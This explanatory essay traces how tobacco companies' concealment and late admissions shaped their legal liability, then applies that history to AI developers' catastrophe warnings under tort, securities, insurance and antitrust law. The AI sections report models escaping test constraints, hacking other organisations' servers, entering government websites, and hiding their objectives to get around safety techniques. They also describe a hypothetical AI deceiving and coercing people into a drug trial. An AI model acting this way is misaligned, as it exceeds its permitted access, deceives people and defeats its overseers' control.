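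Knowing about a danger can also expose a maker to punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. States generally reserve them for conduct such as fraud or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A public warning helps to show that the maker knew about the danger, but it makes deceit harder to prove. A jury may still be angry that a company knew its product could kill people and did little about it.

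In federal court, if a maker adds a warning after an accident, the injured person cannot use it to prove that the product needed a warning before. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer. It probably does not cover an executive's remark that the old product was dangerous, since the remark is not a safety measure.

### Safer designs and bystanders

A maker usually can't leave a dangerous design unchanged and rely on a warning label. Section 2(b) of the Restatement treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The commentary adds that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design, because even careful people miss warnings, forget them or make mistakes. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a worker lost a foot to the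 compacting blade of a garbage truck. The danger was obvious, but Massachusetts's highest court still let him hold the maker responsible for a design that could have been safer. The court reasoned that a warning can't prevent a momentary slip, and that a worker may have to use the machine or lose the job.

However, the injured person normally has to identify a safer design. This is difficult when the danger seems inseparable from the product, a problem the law's drafters considered with cigarettes in mind. As Givelber recounted in *Cigarette Law* (1998), an early draft of the 1965 Restatement would have made sellers liable for "unreasonably dangerous" food and similar products. Members of the American Law Institute worried about whiskey, cigarettes and drugs, so they added the word "defective". William Prosser, who led the drafting, explained that "there has to be something wrong with the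 product". The published commentary said that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. Givelber concluded that the law had adapted to cigarettes when it should have made cigarettes adapt to it.

Smokers eventually argued successfully that cigarettes could have been safer, despite the warnings on the packs. In a suit over the death of Marie Evans, who started smoking at 13, the highest court in Massachusetts accepted in 2013 that Lorillard could have sold cigarettes with too little nicotine to cause addiction.

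Warnings are also a poor defense against claims by bystanders. A warning might help a driver protect other people, but it does not show that those people accepted the risk. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a drive shaft apparently fell from a car, which then hit another vehicle. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the carmaker. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because buyers can inspect a product or decide not to buy it.

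The same reasoning appeared in a tobacco case in 1976. According to the US health department's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, a New Jersey court ordered a telephone company to give an office worker, Donna Shimp, a smoke-free workplace, holding that smokers could risk their own health but not that of the people around them. Shimp sued her employer, though, and suing the cigarette makers was harder. In 1997 they settled a class action by flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke, paying $300 million for a research foundation. Individual attendants could still sue for compensation, but they lost most of the cases that went to trial. Bystanders don't face the defense that they accepted the risk, but they still have to prove what caused their illness.

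### The strategy of doubt

In December 1953, researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice had caused cancer. That month the heads of most of the large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health first and to pay for independent research, but said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

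Tobacco companies only needed the scientific argument over whether smoking caused cancer to seem unsettled. That gave smokers a reason to keep smoking and jurors a reason to doubt what had caused a particular person's cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, summed up the approach as "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

Tobacco companies denied the danger of smoking partly because they feared lawsuits. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (Blackstone Today, 2009) reproduces a judge's finding that the companies maintained their public positions on disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes for about fifty years, partly to protect themselves from health-related claims.

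In court, tobacco companies denied that smoking had caused the plaintiff's illness, but also argued that everyone knew smoking was risky and that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke anyway. The two arguments were in tension, but Daynard and Gottlieb noted how useful the second was if medical evidence defeated the first.

The federal warning label strengthened the second argument without requiring the companies to abandon the first. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, reported that smoking was a serious hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then planned to require packs and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. In 1965 Congress instead required a milder warning, on packs only, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred any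 other authority from requiring further health statements on packs or in advertising.

Congress strengthened the label in 1969 to describe smoking as dangerous, and it banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. In exchange, the companies got much broader protection from state law. No state could impose a "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the label.

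### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in New Jersey in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the following year. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the jury found that Liggett had failed to warn her before 1966 and had broken advertised promises that its cigarettes were safe. But it found that she had knowingly and unreasonably faced the danger, and was 80% responsible for her injuries. Her estate received nothing because New Jersey law barred damages for anyone more than half to blame, though her husband won $400,000 for the broken promises.

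The jury blamed Cipollone for knowing about a danger that Liggett had failed to warn her about. She had smoked for more than twenty years before the first warning label appeared, but she continued for many years afterward.

The companies argued that the label laws also blocked most of the family's claims. By the Supreme Court's account, this seems to have been the first case in which they tried that argument, although they had been fighting lawsuits for three decades. The Court held that the 1965 law did not block lawsuits for damages at all, because it only prevented legislators and agencies from requiring other warnings. The 1969 law did block some claims:

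| Claim | Effect of the 1969 law |
|---|---|
| The companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising after 1969 | Blocked |
| They were careless in testing, research or other conduct unrelated to advertising | Survived |
| Their advertising played down the official warnings | Blocked |
| They committed fraud by lying about important facts | Survived |
| They hid facts that state law required them to disclose by means other than advertising | Survived |
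| They broke specific promises about safety | Survived |
| They conspired to mislead the public | Survived |
| They could have designed safer cigarettes | Not blocked in general, as the companies conceded |

No majority of justices agreed on the 1969 law as a whole. Four of them drew the distinctions in the table, three would have allowed all the claims, and two would have blocked them all. The family dropped the case later that year. They never collected the $400,000 because an appeals court had ordered a new trial on several issues.

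After *Cipollone*, the required label gave a maker good protection if its advertising kept quiet about the risks, but little protection if it lied. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), in which smokers claimed that Philip Morris had misled them by implying that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. A lower court had treated this as a claim about warnings and dismissed it. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claim proceed, because the duty not to deceive customers applies to every business and is not specific to smoking.

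### Leaked documents and Liggett's admission

In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later, newspapers began reporting on internal Brown & Williamson papers that a former paralegal had secretly copied. In one from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

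These papers undermined the argument about free choice. A smoker who knew cigarettes were unhealthy might not have known they were addictive, which the companies had denied for decades. Industry officials had foreseen the problem. In a 1980 memo, their trade association called addiction "the most potent weapon" that an opposing lawyer could have in a cigarette case.

Daynard and Gottlieb compared two trials from 1996. In *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, the jury saw evidence that the company had hidden what it knew about addiction, and awarded a Florida smoker $750,000. In *Rogers v. American Tobacco*, in Indiana, the jurors did not see the same evidence, decided that the smoker had accepted the risk, and found for the company. The evidence may explain the different verdicts, but the trials also differed in their jurors, lawyers, smokers and state law. Carter's award became the first that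 a tobacco company paid, in 2001, after Brown & Williamson had run out of appeals.

By early 1998, forty states had also sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Cigarette makers could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen to smoke, but a state had made no such choice. In that respect the states resembled bystanders, although they were not seeking compensation for an illness of their own. Many of them also relied on grounds other than product defects. Givelber counted only 11 of the 40 complaints that explicitly used product liability.

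Liggett, the smallest and weakest of the major cigarette makers, was the first to give in. According to PBS, its owner, Bennett LeBow, calculated that losing to even one state could bankrupt the company. In 1996 he settled with five states. When he sought a wider settlement the next year, the states wanted the company's confidential documents and an admission that nicotine is addictive, according to the television series Frontline.

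On 20 March 1997, Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported that, in the same agreement, Liggett settled with 18 states and promised to help them and private lawyers pursue its competitors. Liggett had given the admission in exchange for the settlement, and the admission was more useful to the states because it came with evidence against the rest of the industry.

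The larger companies soon began to settle too. By January 1998, Mississippi, Florida and Texas had obtained $30.3 billion in total. In November 1998, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing.

### Philip Morris's website

Philip Morris moved gradually toward an admission. In August 1997, a lawyer asked its chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, whether 100,000 Americans might have died from diseases partly caused by its cigarettes. Under oath, Bible replied "Might have", according to testimony reprinted in Mother Jones. Five months later, he told Congress that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

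In October 1999, Philip Morris launched a website that acknowledged overwhelming scientific evidence that smoking causes disease and is addictive. The wording left it unclear whether the company agreed with the scientists. After criticism, the company said clearly in October 2000 that it did. The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* (2000) predicted that smokers' lawyers would be able to quote the website against the company.

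Philip Morris expected the website to help it in court. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, studied 153 internal company documents, along with public statements and news reports, and identified two legal benefits that executives saw in admitting that smoking was addictive. Future smokers would find it harder to argue that they had not been told. The admission would also help against a federal racketeering suit filed only weeks before the website appeared. The court could order remedies in that suit only if the companies were likely to commit fraud again, and Philip Morris could cite its website as proof that any fraud had ended.

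The company also wanted to improve its reputation, and spent $250 million on advertising to do so. Elias and colleagues acknowledge that the documents are fragmentary, so it is hard to know how much each motive mattered. But the timing suggests that the racketeering suit was at least part of the reason.

Company witnesses did not always repeat the website's message when they testified. Friedman (2007), in *Philip Morris's website and television commercials use new language to mislead*, compared the website and its drafts with trial testimony and found that the company still argued in court that nobody could prove that smoking causes disease or is addictive. Smokers' lawyers used the contradiction to attack the company's honesty. Friedman, who worked for an institute that supports such lawsuits, thought this might have contributed to several large verdicts.

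The tobacco companies' lawyers had meanwhile relied more on the argument that smoking was a known risk. *Consumer acceptable risk* (Cummings, Brown and Douglas, 2006) examined what the companies told jurors about defects, testing and safer cigarettes in their opening statements at four trials between 1999 and 2002. The companies conceded that smoking was risky but denied making cigarettes more dangerous than necessary. They also argued that nothing they had done or said had kept anyone from quitting, and that they had spent heavily on making the safest cigarette that smokers would accept.

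The companies' legal argument was that cigarettes were dangerous but not defective. Admitting the danger was part of the defense because it let them present each smoker's illness as the result of an informed choice. All three researchers had worked for the companies' opponents in court, but their description fits the companies' interests and the structure of product law. The companies won *Blankenship*, but the defense failed in the other three trials. Jurors in *Engle*, *Boeken* and *Schwarz* awarded huge punitive damages, which judges later reduced or cancelled.

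### The racketeering judgment

The federal government had sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress passed the law in 1970 to fight organized crime, but it also applies to businesses that commit repeated fraud. The government accused the cigarette makers of conspiring to deceive the public, beginning with the Plaza Hotel meeting. The evidence included more than 10,000 documents.

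In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had violated the law. Philip Morris was found liable despite its website. Kessler found that Philip Morris and other companies were likely to commit more violations unless a court stopped them, according to a later summary by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2015). They had continued to mislead people about other matters, including light cigarettes and secondhand smoke. Philip Morris had also damaged its credibility during the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court penalized it in 2004 over the destruction of evidence, after finding that eleven senior executives and officers had broken the rules. The company had kept deleting old emails after the court ordered it to preserve them, while it was advertising its new openness.

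CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported that Kessler exempted Liggett from her orders. The company had left the conspiracy in 1997, when it admitted that smoking was dangerous, and had then helped the states.

The judgment cost the companies much less than the government had wanted. The government first sought $280 billion of their profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that RICO did not allow this. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, the government then asked for a $130 billion program to help people quit, and later cut its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler concluded that the appeals court's reasoning barred her from ordering even that. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to publish "corrective statements" about smoking and their earlier deceptions.

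The companies fought over the wording for eleven years. In 2012, Kessler approved an introduction stating that they had "deliberately deceived the American public". The appeals court rejected it in 2015 because RICO allowed courts to order statements that would prevent future fraud, but not to make the companies confess to past fraud. WLF, a legal group that had supported the companies, welcomed the ruling in its *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017) accepted a revised version, in which each statement begins with a notice that a federal court ordered it. Advertisements carrying the statements ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

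### Did admission or concealment cause the losses?

Cigarette makers started losing in court before they admitted the danger, so the dates don't support the lesson that admitting it ended their run of winning nearly every case. Carter won in 1996, before any major company had made an admission. The $206 billion settlement came in November 1998, eleven months before Philip Morris launched its website. In February and March 1999, juries in California and Oregon awarded punitive damages of $50 million and $79.5 million against Philip Morris.

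Companies that continued to deny addiction also lost in court. When Bible made his partial concession to Congress in 1998, the head of Brown & Williamson declined to use the word "addictive". R.J. Reynolds kept comparing nicotine to caffeine and chocolate after Philip Morris had changed its position. HHS lists punitive verdicts against both Brown & Williamson and R.J. Reynolds between 2000 and 2005.

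Several of the largest losses were explicitly for deception. The $79.5 million Oregon award to the widow of the smoker Jesse Williams was for deceit, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*. It was nearly 97 times the compensation, and Guardino and Daynard noted that a state appeals court allowed this ratio because it found the company's conduct particularly reprehensible. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2007 because jurors may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, but the award eventually stood. The racketeering judgment also required proof of fraud. An honest statement in 1999 could not have been the basis for either result, though it may have made the earlier denials look worse.

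Philip Morris's admission could still have made some later verdicts larger. The $3 billion award in *Boeken* and the $28 billion award in *Bullock* came in 2001 and 2002, when lawyers could contrast the website with the company's behavior in court. But by then jurors were also seeing more internal documents, and Philip Morris was the largest cigarette maker, so there is no way to isolate the website's effect.

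These awards also shrank on appeal. In the 13 cases in HHS's list of punitive verdicts from 1999 to 2010, juries awarded about $179 billion, most of it in *Engle*, a Florida class action. Later rulings left only around $200 million, with one case still on appeal. Even if Philip Morris's admission had caused all of these verdicts, their final cost would have been about a thousandth of the 1998 settlement. The list leaves out the thousands of individual claims that followed *Engle* and the trials that the companies won, so it can't show how an admission changed the companies' chances of winning.

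The evidence suggests that concealment was the main cause of the industry's losses, but other factors contributed. The states had better-funded lawyers than individual smokers did, they avoided the argument about personal choice, and by the 1990s the medical evidence was overwhelming. The *Cipollone* jury heard about internal documents in 1988 and still rejected the fraud claims, so proof of concealment did not guarantee a loss. The documents that emerged from 1994 onward were more damaging, especially on addiction.

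The contrast between Liggett and Philip Morris suggests that an admission protects a company more when the company also changes its conduct. Liggett gave up its documents and helped its opponents, while Philip Morris kept contesting in court the same facts it had published on its website. But Liggett was also a small company with little money to take, and the states had a special reason to reward the first company to break with the industry. Liggett still faced lawsuits after its admission, and in 2013 it agreed to pay $110 million to settle about 4,900 claims by Florida smokers.

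No major cigarette maker warned the public early and candidly, so no jury in a tobacco case has had to judge such a warning. A company that had given one in 1954 would have handed smokers proof that it knew about the danger, but it would have avoided the fraud claims and could more easily have argued that later customers had accepted the risk. It would still have faced claims that it could have made a safer cigarette, and claims from people exposed to secondhand smoke.

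Admitting the danger late did not free cigarette makers from liability for the decades they had spent denying it. In 2019, almost twenty years after Philip Morris launched its website, a jury awarded Pamela Laramie, the widow of a Massachusetts smoker, $10 million in punitive damages against the company, according to LexisNexis.

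## What AI companies' warnings mean for courts, investors and insurers

The leading AI companies have warned that their products could cause a catastrophe before any has happened, which no major cigarette maker did. If one of their models killed thousands of people, the victims' families could not easily accuse the company of hiding the danger, so they would ask why it had gone ahead anyway. Most of the victims would also be bystanders, so the company could not argue that they had known and accepted the risk.

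### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the injury and, as in product cases, that the harm was foreseeable. Public warnings help to prove foreseeability mainly when they are specific. A patient hurt when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital would get more help from Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet than from a statement that AI might end humanity.

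Specific warnings also matter when a criminal misuses a model. A careless company is often not liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless it could have foreseen that crime. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. If someone used one of those models to carry out such an attack, the company would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

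A company can foresee a danger and still have taken reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

For extinction, the right-hand side is too large for the comparison to be useful. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, eight billion lives are worth about $100 quadrillion, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about $100 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A jury that applied the formula to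 that estimate could find almost any release negligent.

Human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. After a smaller disaster, injured people would have to identify a specific precaution the company skipped and prove that it would have protected them. Many businesses would have no case, because American courts generally don't let people who had no prior relationship with a company recover purely financial losses through negligence. If AI agents took over the internet, a shop that lost a month's sales probably couldn't sue, however clearly Amodei had predicted the takeover.

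Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages could use the warnings to show that a company knew about the danger, and Anthropic's prospectus could also help them argue that it went ahead regardless. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's concession that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic could reply that it tests its models, has restricted access to some of them, and discloses accidents. The jury would probably care most about what the company had done about the particular danger that led to the injury.

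Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey surveyed existing law for the research organization RAND in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). They thought careless developers already faced substantial liability, but that it was very uncertain how courts in different states would apply existing rules to AI.

### Liability without fault

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the American Law Institute's current Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

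The companies' warnings meet the first condition only if they describe a danger that care cannot remove, and most are not worded that way. Anthropic's prospectus describes AI as a possible catastrophe "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards". Read literally, this is a danger that a careful company can avoid, which makes it a matter for negligence. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose liability without fault for shipping a toxic chemical by rail, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. But ABC News reported that Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have circumvented them. This comes much closer to admitting that the danger remains even when the company is careful.

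The second condition is also difficult. Only a few companies train frontier models, but about half of American adults use chatbots. The Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity, although few companies do it, because the wires reach most buildings. A court could reason the same way about AI. An injured person might do better to define the activity narrowly, for example as testing how well a model can hack. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would avoid some of this argument by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

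### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if the company expects to still exist and be able to pay. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, less than 1% of the estimated cost of COVID-19. A company in this position has the same financial reason to fear a $1 trillion disaster as a $16 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

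Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should charge developers for catastrophic risk when their systems cause a smaller harm that someone can sue over. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial gets too few volunteers, so it deceives and coerces other people into taking part. The participants' medical bills are an ordinary loss, but the episode also shows that the developer released a system it could not control. A more capable system with the same defect might have done far worse. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. He would also treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and require developers to carry liability insurance.

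Suppose a security test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million per test. If one test in five leads to a successful lawsuit over some smaller harm, the developer must pay an extra $50 million in each of those lawsuits for its expected payments to equal the expected loss. Weil would also increase the extra amount when the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. A developer would therefore pay much more if its AI escaped a test and hacked another company than if its chatbot libeled someone.

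The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to a punitive award this large. If the victim in this example had lost $500,000, the award would be 100 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. In 2007, when it sent the case of Jesse Williams's widow back to the lower court, it added that jurors may consider harm that might have happened, but only to the person suing. That person would also die in an extinction, but their share of the expected loss would be one part in eight billion.

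Another objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The one in a million above is invented, and if the true figure were one in 100,000, the award should be ten times larger. Jurors would have to choose between experts who disagree, and they would probably hear what the company's executives had said. An executive who has publicly estimated the risk has given the other side's lawyer a number to use, so the proposal might discourage the warnings that make the risk easier to see. Courts could reduce this problem by basing the award on what the developer did rather than what its executives said, since a company whose executives say nothing creates the same danger by running the same test.

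The proposal would also fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself. The incidents of summer 2026 weaken this objection, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had smaller accidents first. Hugging Face could in principle have brought the kind of lawsuit Weil had in mind.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk before any accident happens. The government would insure them against losses that no private insurer could cover, and charge them a fee based on the danger they posed. To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. This would avoid the constitutional limits on punitive damages, but it would need new legislation and would still depend on people's guesses about the risk.

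### Lawsuits that quote the warnings

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already used Altman's warnings in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, and a blog post from the same year about a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. It also quotes Altman on the guns, gold and gas masks he had stored in case of disaster.

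Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or cause mental decline or addiction in teenagers. The state raises extinction in a separate claim that ChatGPT's design is defective, arguing that the dangers OpenAI and Altman know about, including "the extinction of humanity", outweigh the product's benefits.

The warnings are weak support for a design-defect claim, which has to connect the defect to an injury. The complaint soon moves on to deaths and addiction in Florida. Altman's 2015 remarks also predate ChatGPT by seven years.

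Two less dramatic passages in the complaint would probably be more useful at trial. One quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. That warning concerns a specific product and a specific harm. The other alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI that could cause human extinction, but provided only 1% to 2%. If the state can prove this, the extinction warning will make the broken promise look worse.

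In late September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request, part of the June case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), cited recent incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints, hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Such incidents are more useful to a judge deciding whether the danger is urgent than an old joke about the end of the world.

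In his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, Elon Musk also quoted Altman's early warnings to argue that the company had abandoned its founding charitable purpose. Many of the other lawsuits against OpenAI since 2025 concern suicides or killings, and in those cases chat logs are much better evidence than anything an executive has said about human extinction.

### Why a prospectus is different

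A company can be vague about dangers in an interview or essay, but the risk factors in a prospectus it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to cover the important dangers to the investment. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A remote danger can therefore require disclosure if it is large enough.

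Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact, or left out one that it needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the filing carefully, but the company can't use that defense.

Since 1995, federal law has protected many forecasts by companies that are already listed, if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. But judges have developed a similar doctrine, under which a specific warning can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. A company going public therefore has a strong reason to put detailed warnings beside its forecasts.

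An AI company also has a reason to report accidents. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing security problems as merely possible after it had discovered one. This may explain why Anthropic's filing disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reported three such models in the summer.

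The website The State of AI argued that the prospectus made Anthropic's warnings more serious, because a false prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, whereas years of talk about existential risk had done the company little harm and had helped its brand. This is true, but the threat of a lawsuit mostly encourages companies to list more dangers, since leaving one out can be expensive and adding one to a long list does them almost no harm. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted to mention extinction even if nobody at the company believed the risk was real.

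With the chief executive's own estimate on record, Anthropic would have found it hard to defend a prospectus that left out extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published on 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk. Because the company's earlier voluntary warnings had made the one in the prospectus almost compulsory, it adds little to the evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

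### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills called it "unusually candid" and counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus from 2012. Much of the length probably comes from current legal practice and from Anthropic's complicated business, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. The filing of the quantum computing company Quantinuum had 50,400 words of risk factors, even though it did not need to discuss human extinction.

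Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes extinction risk seriously, thought Anthropic had played down the danger in its filing. He objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary business problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

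The wording supports him. In the main sentence, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic does not say there that it shares the concerns. It refers to advanced AI in general and gives no probability. An investor who read only this sentence would not guess that the chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

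Mills has a stronger argument when the filing describes Anthropic's own models. Nolan quotes passages in which the company says its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These are full risk admissions because they concern Anthropic's own product and partly describe things that have already happened. They are also the passages an injured person's lawyer would most likely read to a jury.

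In the filing, Anthropic is frank about what it has observed in its models but guarded about where that could lead. This is roughly what securities law encourages, because a company takes a bigger risk by hiding a known fact than by describing a distant possibility cautiously.

OpenAI has published nothing to compare it with. Its June 2026 filing with the SEC was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described reports that the company might wait until 2027 to sell shares.

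### How investors reacted

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). It had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). On the first day of trading, 19 November, the price rose above $111 and then settled at around $97 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

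Investors did not necessarily dismiss the warnings. Amodei had been giving them for years, so the prospectus contained little about extinction that was new to the market, and the price may already have reflected investors' view of that risk. They voiced more ordinary doubts. One investment manager told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the uncertainty about Anthropic's competitive position and the size of its market.

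The risk of extinction also gives investors little reason to pay less for one company's shares, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. A smaller catastrophe, such as one that kills thousands of people, could ruin Anthropic but leave the rest of the market intact, so it gives an investor who takes the filing seriously more reason to worry than extinction does.

### Insurance

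According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The warning matters as much to bystanders as to shareholders, because if the damage exceeded Anthropic's insurance and assets combined, victims would not receive full compensation even if they won in court.

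Insurers normally rely on accidents being mostly independent. One driver's crash doesn't make other drivers crash, so everyone's premiums can cover the few who do. But millions of people may use the same AI model, and one flaw could harm many of them at once. Insurers also lack the long record of past losses that they use to set car premiums, and no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

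Some insurers were seeking to limit their exposure to AI well before Anthropic's filing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the damage from the disasters AI executives describe. When private insurers could not cover a nuclear accident, Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability.

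An insurer might also cite an executive's warnings as a reason not to pay claims under a developer's existing insurance, because ordinary liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The argument would usually fail, because foreseeing that something might happen is different from expecting it. It would be stronger if engineers had reported a specific flaw and the company had released the model anyway. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, which limits how much an insurer could pay under Weil's proposal.

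### The antitrust lawsuit

Executives who call for a slowdown can expose their companies to a different kind of lawsuit, one alleging collusion. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful deal between competitors.

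American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict competition, which could include agreeing to release better products more slowly. Good intentions are not a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

The subscribers' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it isn't enough that competitors behaved alike, and public praise for the same idea from several executives is even weaker evidence. The subscribers would also need to show that the companies actually slowed down and that this harmed customers. A long-standing doctrine lets companies lobby together, even for laws that reduce competition, so it protects the executives to the extent that they were asking for government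 rules.

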